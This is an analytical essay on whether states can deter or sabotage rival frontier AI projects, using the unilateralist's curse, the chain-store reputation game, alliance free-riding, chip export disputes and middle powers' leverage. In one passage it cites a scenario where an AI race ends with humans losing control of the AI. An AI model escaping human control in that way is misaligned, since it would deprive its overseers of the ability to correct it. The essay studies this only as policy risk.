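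Suppose each rival independently has a 5% chance of wrongly judging a harmless project dangerous, and attacks if it does. The chance of a mistaken strike is 10% with two rivals, 23% with five and 40% with ten, even though none of them is aggressive or biased. Bostrom and colleagues also give the historical case of the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who realised in 1939 that uranium fission could produce an enormous explosion and at first told nobody. When war broke out, he judged it likely that Germany was working on a bomb and confided in colleagues, which set off Britain's atomic project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat.

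One remedy is for each state to require stronger evidence before acting, by asking how much it would trust its own estimate if every other state had considered acting and declined. In the paper's example, where errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of 1, a lone agent should act on any estimate above 0, while each of two agents should require 0.54 and each of four should require 1. With four agents, raising the bar from 0 to 1 cuts the chance that an action with a true value of −1 goes ahead from about half to 9%, while an action worth +1 still goes ahead 94% of the time.

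Armstrong (2012), in *Nash equilibrium of identical agents facing the Unilateralist's Curse*, proves that no agent can gain by departing from the best common rule. The proof assumes that the agents can't communicate, have identical preferences and are equally likely to see any given piece of evidence. Rival states don't have identical preferences, and a government that would gain from delaying a competitor has a reason to set a lower threshold for acting than would be best for everyone.

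A majority vote would be even more effective. If five states vote and each is wrong 5% of the time, a majority wrongly approves a strike about once in 900 cases. But a vote could warn the target, and a government that believes its survival is at stake is unlikely to accept being outvoted.

All these figures assume independent errors. If ten governments rely on the same leaked memo and read it the same way, the chance of a mistaken strike is 5%, not 40%. The chance would come close to 40% only if the governments had separate intelligence services with their own sources. Bostrom and colleagues also admit that many people who defied their peers turned out to be right, such as Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. A government that is alone in seeing a danger will sometimes be right too.

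### Too little sabotage and too much

The two results rest on different assumptions. In the volunteer's dilemma, everyone agrees the project is dangerous, everyone knows the others agree, and whoever acts is worse off for it. In the unilateralist's curse, opinions differ, and acting brings no special disadvantage. The simple calculation at the start leaves out both the disadvantage of acting and the disagreement.

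Both effects can operate at once. Suppose each state wrongly sees danger 5% of the time. When it does, it assumes the others see it too and hopes one of them will act, so it abstains as often as it would in the volunteer's dilemma. The last column of the table shows the result, with *c*/*B* at 0.25 throughout.

| Rivals | Someone acts, at 30% each, independently | Someone acts against a real danger, volunteer's dilemma | Someone attacks a harmless project, no free-riding | Someone attacks a harmless project, with free-riding |
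|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 100% | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 51% | 94% | 10% | 7% |
| 5 | 83% | 82% | 23% | 7% |
| 10 | 97% | 79% | 40% | 7% |

Free-riding cancels nearly all the growth in mistaken strikes, but real dangers go unanswered more often. This result depends heavily on the assumption behind the last column. A state whose evidence comes from its own spy inside a foreign laboratory knows that other states probably haven't seen it. It can't rely on them to act, so it acts itself, and the curse applies in full. More rivals are therefore likely to mean too little sabotage of openly dangerous projects and too much sabotage of secret ones whose danger is ambiguous. Barnett and Scher already rate the risk of war as high in a world where threats of sabotage hold AI back, and mistaken strikes would add to that risk.

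Inaction by others is also hard to interpret. With five rivals, the other four all stay idle 25% of the time if the danger is real and obvious, and about 94% of the time if the project is harmless. A government should therefore treat the others' inaction as evidence that it has misjudged the danger, but they may also be waiting for someone else to act.

Giving the decision to one state would solve both problems, because that state could not leave the job to others and only one state could act in error. Bostrom and colleagues illustrate this with a deliberately silly rule that only the tallest person able to act may decide. The obvious candidates for AI are the two leading powers, but neither would trust the other to judge its own project. Hendrycks and colleagues mention joint off-switches, which several states would control together, and inspections that could give all of them the same evidence.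 Inspections would reduce disagreement but not settle which state should bear the burden of acting on the findings.

### Which kinds of enforcement invite free-riding

Sabotage isn't the only way to stop a project. States can also withhold chips or pool what they know, and the incentive to free-ride differs for each. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguishes public goods by how individual efforts combine:

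- With a summation good, everyone's contributions add up.
- With a weakest-link good, the smallest contribution sets the level for all, as with a chain or a sea wall that each owner maintains in part.
- With a best-shot good, only the largest contribution counts.

Groups come much closer to providing what they need when the result depends on the smallest contribution (the weakest-link rule) than when it depends on the total (summation). They fall further short than under summation when the result depends on the largest contribution (the best-shot rule). *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) found the same pattern in experiments where players contributed one after another.

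Sabotage is close to a best-shot good, because one capable attacker is enough and a second adds little. Of the three tools, it is the most exposed to free-riding. Monitoring is closer to a summation good, since one state's satellite images add to another's customs records and a third's intercepted messages. States can still free-ride on monitoring, but governments have their own reasons to collect intelligence because it has many other uses.

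Denying chips is a weakest-link good when several suppliers sell the same thing, meaning that it is only as effective as the least committed supplier. If three countries make equivalent machines, a refusal by two of them achieves little. No supplier can leave the job to the others, which removes the usual temptation to free-ride. But if each supplier has a 90% chance of holding firm, independently of the others, all of them do so 73% of the time with three suppliers and 35% of the time with ten. This is the unilateralist's curse in reverse, which Bostrom and colleagues discuss as "spoiling", with the Security Council veto as an example.

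Some inputs work differently. A chip factory needs many kinds of machine, and if one country is the only source of one kind, it can stop the factory by refusing to sell. Denial is then a best-shot good, and other countries can free-ride on that country's refusal. As new suppliers appear, export controls can come to depend on those suppliers refusing too.

### What allies have paid

Military alliances offer the longest record of states sharing the cost of protection. Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, start from two imaginary allies, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. Each would buy defence until another unit was worth less to it than it cost, and Big Atlantis buys more because it values defence more. Once Big Atlantis has bought what it wants, Little Atlantis already has more protection than it would have bought for itself, so it buys nothing. (If countries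 spend some of the money their ally's defence saves them on extra defence, the small ally contributes a little, but still less than its share.) The alliance buys too little defence because neither country counts the benefit to the other.

Olson and Zeckhauser tested whether larger allies spend a larger share of their national product on defence, using 1964 data for 14 NATO members. The United States spent 9.0% and Luxembourg 1.7%. The rank correlation between the size of a country's economy and the share it spent on defence was 0.49, which is statistically significant but far from perfect. Portugal, one of the smallest members, spent 7.7%, more than any ally except the United States. It was fighting an independence movement in Angola, and Olson and Zeckhauser argue that such private benefits make allies contribute more.

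Later studies found free-riding, but mostly did not find that the smallest allies did it most. Large countries have wider interests, so they might spend more even if nobody were free-riding. Neumayer and Plumper (2015), in *Free-riding in alliances*, avoided this problem by measuring how smaller NATO members responded to growth in American and Soviet military spending between 1956 and 1988. The great majority free-rode, but the smallest did so no more than the rest. Pedersen and Ohrt found no link in NATO between the size of a country's economy and the share it spent on defence between 2009 and 2019. Small allies did free-ride, but less than expected, because they had particular benefits to gain. Alley (2021), in *Reassessing the Public Goods Theory of Alliances*, compared 204 alliances formed between 1919 and 2007 and found little evidence that members with a small share of the group's economy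 free-ride.

For AI, this means a country's size is a poor guide to whether it will help enforce a limit. Its own potential gains and losses are probably a better guide. Sabotage can bring private benefits, since a state that breaks into a rival's project may steal the model before wrecking it. Alliance spending is also mostly a summation good, where each contribution adds to the total, while sabotage needs only one attacker. These studies may therefore understate how much free-riding to expect over sabotage.

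Olson and Zeckhauser note that in all-out war, an ally may keep up its own effort however much its partners do, as Britain did between 1941 and 1944 while the United States mobilised. A clear and immediate AI danger might have a similar effect. But in ordinary times, they argue, the larger power has a weak bargaining position because it can't credibly threaten to stop defending an ally whose defeat would strengthen the common enemy. Likewise, the United States could hardly punish reluctant partners by letting a Chinese superintelligence project go ahead.

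### The chip-export coalition

The United States, the Netherlands and Japan all restrict exports of chipmaking machines to China. The United States tightened its controls in October 2022, and the other two introduced theirs in 2023. The Netherlands matters because it is home to ASML, the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon with extreme ultraviolet light. China can't buy those, but the controls leave a gap for the previous generation, which uses deep ultraviolet (DUV) light. ASML still sells some DUV machines to China and services those already there.

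A proposed US law, the MATCH Act, is meant to close the gap. According to EconoTimes' *Dutch Government Pushes Back on Proposed U.S. Limits on China's Access* (2026), the bill covers immersion DUV machines, the most capable kind, and support for equipment that China already has. If allies don't align their controls within 150 days, Washington would impose its own restrictions on their equipment. Up to $9 billion of ASML's sales are at stake, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026).

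The Dutch government formally rejected the bill in November 2026, citing sovereignty and economic risk, according to IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026). The trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that he was working with Germany, France and the European Commission to stop it. If the bill passes, the government will ask Washington not to enforce it and will consider countermeasures, according to Reuters reporting cited in Ma's *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (2026), published in China's state-run Global Times. Before a technology summit on December 2, the prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the bill "extremely unwise", according to People's Daily Online's *U.S. push to rein in ASML sparks backlash over long-arm jurisdiction* (2026). Chinese state media have an interest in the dispute, but the Dutch news site IO+ also describes a firm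 rejection.

The dispute partly fits Olson and Zeckhauser's theory, because the Netherlands would bear much of the cost of a wider ban while every country that fears Chinese AI would share the benefit. There is also a weakest-link problem. Japan makes immersion DUV machines too, so the Netherlands would gain little by giving up its sales unless Japan did the same. Let *v* be what a complete ban is worth to the Netherlands, *r* the chance that all other suppliers comply, and *k* the cost in lost sales. Joining the ban is worthwhile only if *rv* exceeds *k*. The American bill would raise *r* by pressing all the suppliers at once, and lower *k* by making the sales harder to keep even if the Netherlands stayed out.

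But the Dutch already forgo sales of the most advanced machines, so they are not simply free-riding. Their stated objection is largely about who decides, and the foreign minister, Tom Berendsen, said in Beijing in November that the Netherlands must make its own export-control decisions. The Dutch may also value a complete ban less than Washington does, in which case persuasion would do more than burden-sharing. The public record doesn't show how much each motive matters, and the same difficulty would arise with any ally that declined to help enforce a limit on AI.

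Coalitions of this kind are also slow. Dutch ministers were in Washington to discuss the bill in June 2026, their second visit in a short time, according to NL Times' *Dutch government irritated by U.S. plans for new ASML export restrictions* (2026). In early December the Dutch and U.S. governments were still arguing, and the bill would allow another 150 days after it became law. Hendrycks and Khoja expect an intelligence recursion to take months to years. Suppliers that began negotiating only once they saw one under way could easily be too late, and the target would still have the chips it had already bought.

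## Does a threat made to one developer affect all the others?

When a government sabotages an AI project, or ignores one that has passed the government's declared limit, it shows every other developer what it is willing to do. If the others take notice, a threat against one developer is partly a threat against all, and the government may enforce its limit in a case it cares little about to deter developers in cases it cares about more.

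### Commitments that depend on each other

In *The Art of Commitment*, a 1966 chapter on nuclear strategy, Thomas Schelling argued that American threats were interdependent. The United States had to react to the Soviet Union in one place so that Soviet leaders would believe it would react in another. He thought this was why it stayed committed to Berlin. If the United States let the Soviet Union take California and then fought with full force over Texas, he wrote, Soviet leaders could claim it had broken a promise, because by giving up California it had practically told them they could have Texas.

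Schelling didn't think a government could give this status to anything it chose. He doubted that the United States could identify itself with Pakistan as it did with Britain, however many treaties it signed. He also thought a government could limit the damage of inaction by preparing people for it. When the Berlin Wall went up, many people expected the United States to respond, and it lost some credibility when it didn't. The loss would have been smaller if nobody had expected a response. This is a reason for governments to keep their AI limits narrow, since a promise to stop every dangerous project stakes their reputation on cases they won't want to fight over.

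### The chain-store game

Reinhard Selten, in *The chain store paradox* (1978), tested this kind of reasoning in a simple game. A chain store has branches in several towns. In each town, one after another, a local competitor decides whether to open a shop, and the chain then either starts a price war or tolerates the newcomer. For AI, the chain store becomes a government that has threatened to sabotage any project past some limit, and the competitors become developers deciding in turn whether to cross it. The payoffs, in the version that later theorists used, are:

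| What happens | Developer gets | Government gets |
|---|---|---|
| Developer stays within the limit | 0 | *a* (more than 1) |
| Developer crosses, government yields | *b* (between 0 and 1) | 0 |
| Developer crosses, government attacks | *b* − 1 | −1 |

An attack would hurt both the government and the developer, so if there were only one developer, it would cross the red line and the government would yield. Now suppose 20 developers decide in turn. The last one crosses, because the government has no later developers to deter and would yield. The nineteenth can predict this. Attacking it wouldn't change the last developer's choice, so the government would yield again, and the nineteenth crosses too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier developer, back to the first, so none of them believes the threat, however many there are.

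Selten didn't think real people would behave like this. In the 1974 working-paper version, he called the result a "disturbing disagreement" between plausible behaviour and game theory, and suggested that explaining it would require a theory of limited rationality.

*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) shows that a little uncertainty can be enough to make a threat against one developer affect the others. Selten's argument needs everyone to be certain that the government dislikes attacking. Kreps and Wilson instead suppose a small probability *p* that it is tough, meaning that it would rather attack than yield even in a single round. Every developer sees all the earlier moves and revises *p* accordingly. An ordinary government then has a reason to attack early on, because yielding once would prove that it isn't tough, and every remaining developer would cross the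 line.

A developer that crosses the limit gains *b* if the government yields and loses 1 − *b* if the government attacks, so it stays within the limit when it thinks the chance of an attack is above *b*. The last developer expects an attack only from a tough government, so it stays within the limit if *p*, the chance that the government is tough, is greater than *b*.

With two developers left and *p* below *b*, an ordinary government attacks just often enough to keep the last developer guessing. An attack must raise the last developer's belief from *p* to exactly *b*, and by the usual rule for updating probabilities this means that the total chance of an attack was *p*/*b*. The second-to-last developer stays within the limit if *p*/*b* exceeds *b*, in other words if *p* exceeds *b*². Repeating the step for earlier developers gives a general rule. With *n* developers still to decide, the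 next one stays within the limit if

*p* > *b*^*n*

If *b* = 0.5 and there is a 1% chance that the government is tough, developers stay within the limit until six are left, because 0.5^7 (about 0.8%) is below 1% and 0.5^6 (about 1.6%) is above it. With 20 developers, the first 14 comply.

| Developers still to decide | Chance the government would attack the next crossing | What the next developer does |
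|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | Crosses |
| 2 | 2% | Crosses |
| 4 | 8% | Crosses |
| 6 | 32% | Crosses |
| 7 | 64% | Complies |
| 8 or more | 100% | Complies |

Extra developers therefore strengthen the threat, while extra states that could carry it out may weaken it, as the volunteer's dilemma showed. Milgrom and Roberts likewise found in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence* (1982) that a firm facing several possible competitors may gain by punishing the early ones, even if each punishment seems wasteful on its own. Kreps and Wilson describe a variation, credited to Milgrom, where every developer knows that the government isn't tough. The threat can still work as long as each developer is unsure whether the others know.

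The result is less comforting if the prize is large. Let *G* be a developer's gain from crossing unpunished and *L* its loss if the government attacks, so that *b* = *G*/(*G* + *L*). If superintelligence is worth nine times what the developer would lose to sabotage, *b* is 0.9, and a 1% chance that the government is tough deters nobody unless at least 44 developers are still to decide. Even with a 20% chance, at least 16 must still be to decide, which is probably more than the number of serious frontier projects. If crossing is worthwhile even for a developer that expects an attack, the threat isn't capable, and a reputation for carrying it out won't deter that developer.

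The game also assumes that developers decide one at a time. If several cross the line at once, none can learn from what happened to the others. When one government repeatedly faces a single rival, both have reputations to protect. Kreps and Wilson show that if each is unsure how tough the other is, the game becomes a war of attrition, in which each side usually holds out for one more round even though both lose in the short run. This probably describes the United States and China better than it describes a government facing many small developers.

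### What the effect requires

An attack on one AI project deters other developers only if they know about it, think their own case is similar, and believe the attacking government could do it again. Sabotage of AI projects often meets none of these conditions.

Covert sabotage does little to build a reputation because other developers can't be sure it happened. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10% chance that some state sabotages projects past the limit, and that large training runs fail 20% of the time without such a state and 90% of the time with one. When the developer hears that a rival's run has failed, its estimate rises from 10% to 33%. If a government openly claimed the attack, the estimate would rise to nearly 100%. If the rival keeps the failure quiet, as a company with nervous investors might, the estimate stays at 10%. Even a developer that correctly suspects sabotage doesn't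 know which state was responsible, so it doesn't know whose threats to believe next time.

Anonymous sabotage may still deter, as Hendrycks and Khoja argue, but a secret attack adds little to the fear, which has to come from another source, such as general knowledge of how vulnerable data centres are. Secrecy also removes the reputational benefit that might have persuaded a state to act. A government could claim responsibility afterwards or tell selected rivals in private, but it would lose some deniability.

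For a threat to one developer to deter the others, they must also see themselves as being in the same position. An American company that ignores its government's limit would expect legal action before sabotage, an ally would expect diplomatic pressure, and China could threaten nuclear retaliation. None of them would learn much about their own prospects from an American attack on a weak state's project. Schelling made a similar point about weapons, noting that an enemy might attack missiles on ships at sea when it would not dare to attack missiles in California.

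In the chain-store game, *n* should therefore count only developers who think their cases are alike. With *b* = 0.5 and *p* = 1%, a group of 12 complies until six are left to decide. If the 12 fall into three groups of four that learn nothing from one another, the first developer in each group faces only an 8% chance of attack, so it crosses the line.

Finally, the government must be able to attack again and care enough about later rounds to do so. Developers who know that a state used up its best secret software flaw in the first attack will expect later attacks to be weaker. Kreps and Wilson also consider a defender that values the future less than the present. In their model, if keeping one developer within the limit is worth twice what the government loses by attacking, a government that values the next round at less than a third of the current one gives in the first time a developer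 crosses the limit, unless it is tough. A government that expects the first superintelligence to settle everything may have little interest in later rounds. It may still attack, but only because it fears that particular project.

### Do governments judge each other by past behaviour?

The idea that reputation is worth fighting for has had large consequences. *What American Credibility Myth?* (Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, 2016) quotes a 1965 US Defense Department memo in which protecting America's reputation made up 70% of the case for staying in Vietnam.

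Some of the best-known historical research suggests that leaders don't judge threats by an opponent's past behaviour. Daryl Press, in *What causes credibility?* (2001), used American and British archives to study three crises over Berlin and Cuba between 1958 and 1962. The Soviet Union repeatedly made threats and then backed down, yet its credibility rose, because American and British officials looked at its power and what it had at stake. They worried constantly about their own reputation but paid little attention to their opponent's. Press found the same pattern in the 1930s, when German leaders believed British and French threats while the military balance favoured the Allies and dismissed them when it shifted towards Germany.

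Mercer (1996) studied three crises before the First World War, two over Morocco and one over Bosnia-Herzegovina, and concluded that a reputation isn't worth fighting for. He argues that leaders attribute an opponent's retreat to circumstances but its firmness to character, so an opponent can gain a reputation for toughness but not for weakness.

The main statistical reply is *Revisiting Reputation* (2015), by Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo. They used data on 2,332 militarised incidents between countries from 1816 to 2001, ranging from threats to wars. For each pair of countries in each year, they recorded whether one started a dispute with the other, and whether the target had recently yielded in a dispute without using force. They assumed the effect of yielding faded over ten years, and controlled for military capability, distance, alliances and how often the target got into disputes.

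A country that had yielded the year before was more than twice as likely to face a new challenge as one that had not yielded for ten years. A country with no military victory in the previous ten years was 50% more likely to face a challenge than one that had won the year before. A change of leader did not eliminate the effect of yielding.

Much of the extra risk a government faced after yielding came from the country that had already won a concession. When Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo left that country out, the increase in risk fell from over 100% to about 60%. That is still substantial, and it is the best available estimate of how far bystanders learn from a dispute that didn't involve them. But the effect depended on the subject of the dispute. Yielding over territory made a new territorial challenge more than 15 times as likely, while yielding over something else had a much smaller effect that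 was not statistically significant. Observers therefore probably can't infer much about a government's AI threats from its record on fishing rights or trade, and no government has a long record of attacking AI projects.

Related evidence comes from civil wars, mainly through the work of the political scientist Barbara Walter. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo note that governments that make concessions to separatists are more likely to face further challenges than governments that hold firm. These conflicts are closer to the chain-store game than most disputes between states are, because one government faces several groups that can watch each other.

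The two camps disagree partly about where to look for evidence. Press studied what leaders said to each other during crises. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo argue that by then leaders have already used an opponent's past behaviour to judge how much it cares about the issue, so they discuss its interests and seldom mention its record. In their example, before Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, its foreign minister had concluded from Suez and Rhodesia that Britain would not fight over its former empire. A historian who looked only at the weeks after the invasion would have found little trace of that reasoning. Press accepts that such earlier reasoning would count as evidence that reputation matters, but his research gives it much less attention.

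In *Doubling Down on Reputation* (War on the Rocks, 2016), Dianne Pfundstein Chamberlain objected that Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo measure who won earlier disputes, not perceptions. Their result might show only that countries good at winning disputes get into fewer of them. She also found that the United States carried out every threat it made to force another state to change its behaviour in crises between 1945 and 2007. Yet after the Cold War such threats failed more often than not. In 2003 Saddam Hussein expected an American attack and still refused to give in, because he doubted that the United States would accept the losses and expense of removing him. An AI developer could likewise expect sabotage and carry on, believing it could rebuild faster than the saboteur could return.

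Scholars increasingly agree that both states and leaders have reputations, according to *Domestic Sources of International Reputation*. The article argues that even domestic decisions can affect a leader's reputation abroad, and reports that one of Ronald Reagan's domestic decisions impressed Soviet officials. If so, the way a government treats its own AI companies could influence foreign developers, though probably less than a similar case abroad would.

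### The H200 chip

On the same day in December 2025, the US government enforced an export limit on AI chips against one group and relaxed it for another. The chips were Nvidia's H100 and H200. Prosecutors in Texas had called their export to China "strictly prohibited".

The Justice Department's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* announced that Houston businessman Alan Hao Hsu and his company had pleaded guilty to smuggling. They and others had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of the two chips between October 2024 and May 2025. The department also charged Benlin Yuan and Fanyue Gong, and alleged that Gong's workers had replaced Nvidia's labels with those of a fake company. Both men pleaded not guilty, according to The Wire China.

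Hours after the announcement, President Trump said Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved customers in China in exchange for a 25% surcharge (Bloomberg Law, *Nvidia Wins Trump’s Approval to Sell H200 AI Chips in China*, 2025). Many of the smuggled chips were H200s.

The new policy soon complicated Gong and Yuan's trial. One defendant's lawyers argued that records of Trump's deliberations might show their client was innocent, and in June 2026 the judge ordered prosecutors to hand over unpublished White House material, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump’s China-Nvidia Dealing Threatens DOJ Chip Smuggling Trial* (2026). The judge withdrew the order within weeks but delayed the trial, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge in Nvidia Suit Withdraws Demand for White House Records* (2026).

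Aaron Zelinsky, a former national security prosecutor, told Bloomberg Tax that the government was "sending mixed messages" about how important the controls were. Elly Rostoum of the Center for European Policy Analysis saw no contradiction, telling CyberScoop that prosecutors must enforce the law as it stood at the time of the offence, even if the White House later loosens it.

Rostoum is right about the law. Changing a rule is different from failing to punish someone who breaks it, and in the chain-store game only the failure to punish signals weakness. But other developers may care more about how the rule changed. Nvidia had asked for the change and had a great deal of revenue to offer. A large company could reasonably conclude that it should negotiate over a limit, and a small company that it should expect prosecution. The Netherlands, an ally under American pressure to give up more sales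 of chipmaking machines, can also point out that Washington has approved sales of its own.

The relaxation led to few sales at first. In July 2026, a US official told Congress that very few H200s had reached China (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). Records released in November show licences for more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips, marked as approved but not shipped (EconoTimes, 2026, *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China*).

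Smuggling seems to have gone on at a much larger scale, despite the public prosecutions. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates, based partly on trade statistics, that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have ended up in China. China records 75 times as much server value coming from Taiwan as Taiwan records sending there. Ordinary servers and goods shipped through third countries explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it. Seeing others punished evidently didn't deter enough smugglers, perhaps because the profits were high and the chance of getting caught was low.

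The Commerce Department tightened its rules again on November 19, 2026, requiring licences for advanced chips going to five more countries but exempting businesses with US headquarters, according to EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026). Chinese experts quoted in Global Times' *US pressure on Nvidia exposes bid to curb China's tech progress* (2026) said that Washington had long wanted tighter controls and was using a controversy at Nvidia as a pretext. The newspaper is state-run and has an interest in saying so. But if Chinese officials think the same, they are attributing American firmness to American interests, much as Press would expect, and another crackdown will do little to change what they believe about the next threat.

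## Can countries other than the United States and China be deterred, or deter others?

The United States and China can probably deter other countries from building frontier AI, and can often stop them more easily by refusing to sell them chips. Other countries have much less power over the two leaders. A few could slow a leading project by withholding equipment, and those with nuclear weapons can probably still deter an invasion, but no country acting alone seems able to stop a superpower from pursuing superintelligence. They have a better chance of winning smaller concessions, such as guaranteed access to the best models.

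### What the other countries have

Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates, partly from customs records, that 72% of AI compute since 2022 is in the United States and about 10% is in China, which leaves about 18% for all other countries. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts worldwide capacity at the equivalent of 17.1 million Nvidia H100 chips, so those other countries have roughly 3 million. American companies own some of the compute in those countries. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle hold an estimated 71% of all AI compute and have data centres in many countries.

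Britain, Germany and Japan used to be leading supercomputing countries but play only marginal roles in AI supercomputing, according to *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025). In June 2026 the Carnegie Endowment, a Washington think tank, reported that all of Europe's major publicly known AI data centres together seemed to have less computing power than Amazon's single giant site for Anthropic. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects little change, with Europe having about 5% of the world's compute by 2031 and all other countries outside the United States and China about 11%.

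The gap in models is just as wide. Stanford counted 50 notable models from the United States in 2025, 30 from China, five from South Korea and one each from Canada, France and the United Kingdom, according to The Korea Times (2026). Stanford decided to raise South Korea's figure to eight after the Korean government asked for further checks, The Asia Business Daily reported. The count is therefore rough, but no plausible revision would bring South Korea close to China. A chart by the writer Dror Poleg, based on Epoch's data, shows that the United States and China account for nearly all the computing power used for frontier models.

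Several countries matter because of what they supply. Taiwan's TSMC makes almost every leading AI chip, the Netherlands has ASML, South Korea makes most of the advanced memory that AI chips need, and Japan sells chipmaking machines and materials. American chipmakers buy 95% of their equipment and materials, worth about $27 billion a year, from companies headquartered in the United States, Europe or Japan, according to industry figures in *US chipmakers rely more on overseas production than supplier data suggests* (Liang and Wang, 2026). But only 68% of it comes from plants in those places.

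A government may therefore have less power over a supply than its companies' market share suggests. *AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026) divides the AI supply chain into 137 elements and records where each country has a position. Companies with Swiss headquarters hold nine positions, but only one involves production in Switzerland. Vietnam has one position through its own companies and four through factories on its soil. Liu and Turobov warn that neither kind of link gives a government control.

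The Gulf states offer energy and capital. Chatham House, a London think tank, considers it plausible that energy will be the main bottleneck for AI by 2030, which would strengthen the Gulf states' position. For now, that position looks weak. Epoch judged in April 2026 that even a prolonged crisis in the Strait of Hormuz probably wouldn't derail data centre construction worldwide, though it could slow construction and disrupt Gulf investment. A Gulf government's threat to withhold money or electricity is therefore unlikely to derail it either.

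Russia, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have nuclear weapons but no leading AI project of their own. Much of Google DeepMind is in Britain, but Google owns it.

### When would anyone threaten a newcomer?

Hendrycks and colleagues wrote that rivals would sabotage "any state's aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance", which in principle covers France or India as well as China. But rivals have little reason to attack a project that is too far behind to matter. Whether a project is that far behind depends on how large the gap is, how fast it is closing, and how soon the leaders expect superintelligence.

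Suppose a newcomer is 24 months behind and the leaders expect superintelligence in three years. If the newcomer closes the gap by six months each year, it needs four years to catch up, and the leaders can ignore it. If it closes the gap by 12 months each year, it needs only two years, and the leaders can't ignore it. A country the leaders had been ignoring could therefore become a threat by buying chips quickly or stealing a model, even if it never took the lead.

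The published red lines don't fit newcomers well. Hendrycks and Khoja would draw the line at an intelligence recursion, which a newcomer could begin even if its models were well behind. A newcomer that caught up by ordinary research would not cross that line. They reject "AGI" as a threshold because it is too vague to shape anyone's expectations. Mazarr sees no obvious point at which to attack even a superpower's project. Leaders would therefore have to judge each newcomer individually, and a country couldn't know in advance how far it could safely go.

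The United States might be able to stop another country's frontier AI project without attacking it. Anton Leicht, a Carnegie fellow who wants middle powers to consider a joint frontier project, estimates in the interview *Anton Leicht on how middle powers avoid losing everything* that it would cost a group of allied democracies about $500 billion over four years. In *The Moonshot*, he argues that no middle power could fund it alone, because private capital markets outside the superpowers are too shallow and governments would have to pay. Such a project would be visible long before it produced anything, and it would probably need American chips, since Nvidia's account for over 60% of the world's AI compute. The United States could stop it by refusing to sell them, though the project's members might retaliate by withholding chipmaking machines.

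Whether sabotage or denial deters a newcomer also depends on what it gets if it stays out. In the inequality from the opening section, set the value of winning at 1 and the value of trying and failing at 0. The threat then works if

*p* > 1 − *h*

where *p* is the chance that the project is stopped and *h* is the value of not trying. If a country can buy good access to American models, *h* might be 0.5, and stopping its project half the time would be enough. If it has no such access, *h* might be 0.1, and the leaders would have to succeed nine times in ten. So cutting countries off from the best models gives them a reason to build their own.

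*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Winter-Levy et al., 2026) describes how the United States ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to cut off all foreign access to Mythos, its most advanced model, and Fable, a more limited public version. Less than two weeks earlier, Anthropic had extended access to Mythos to governments and institutions in 15 partner countries. Washington also barred OpenAI from publicly releasing GPT-5.6. It soon lifted both restrictions, but foreign governments had learned that their access depended on an American decision.

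Segal argues in *The AI Balance of Power*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, that middle powers will never catch up if AI systems can rapidly improve themselves. In that case, deterring newcomers could be unnecessary. If progress is slower and more countries reach the frontier, they will be harder to restrain. *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that a wider spread of AI development would undermine the assumption that the United States and China could agree on limits and simply bring their allies along.

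### Withholding chips and machines

*Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (2025) gives the bleakest assessment of what other countries can threaten. It assumes that there is no effective international agreement and that AI takes over AI research, so the leader's advantage keeps growing. The AI race then probably ends with one superpower dominating everyone, a losing superpower starting a major war, or humans losing control of the AI. Middle powers can't compete, and none can robustly deter a superpower from joining the race. Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could delay a project by withholding supplies, but the superpowers would probably have their own supply chains within "a handful of years".

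A delay of a few years could still be very damaging. Stanford HAI finds that the world's AI compute has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If a country whose compute was growing at that rate received no new chips, it would have about 30% of the compute it had expected after one year and about 9% after two. The United States and China are probably only months apart, so an effective embargo on one of them could decide which wins, even though it couldn't stop both.

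But the suppliers have already used much of their leverage against China, the country most vulnerable to it. Epoch estimates that China is 2.7 times as exposed as the United States to disruptions in chip supply. The Netherlands already refuses to sell China the most advanced lithography machines, and Epoch expects China's Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Suppliers can't threaten China with restrictions they have already imposed, but they can offer to lift those restrictions, which would matter a great deal to China.

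The United States still has a lot to lose from an embargo, but its suppliers are mostly allies that depend on it for protection. Taiwan is the clearest example. A threat to halt TSMC's exports would be capable, because a halt would do enormous harm to American AI companies, but hardly credible, because Taiwan relies on American support to deter a Chinese invasion. In June 2026 Taiwan was considering curbs on AI chip sales to China to align its rules with Washington's, according to The Business Times' *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China* (2026), although its leaders were uneasy about restricting such an important industry. Taiwan seems to value its position in the chip industry more as a way to please the United States than as a way to threaten it.

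Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, is more optimistic. Its plan for middle powers such as Britain, Japan and South Korea relies on the United States needing their help to beat China. Under the plan, they would support the United States and supply its chips in return for access to frontier AI on the same commercial terms as American companies. They would also host data centres, buy stakes in AI companies and build factories, so that cutting them off would hurt the United States too. If it cut them off anyway, they would be ready to sell their chips and machines to China.

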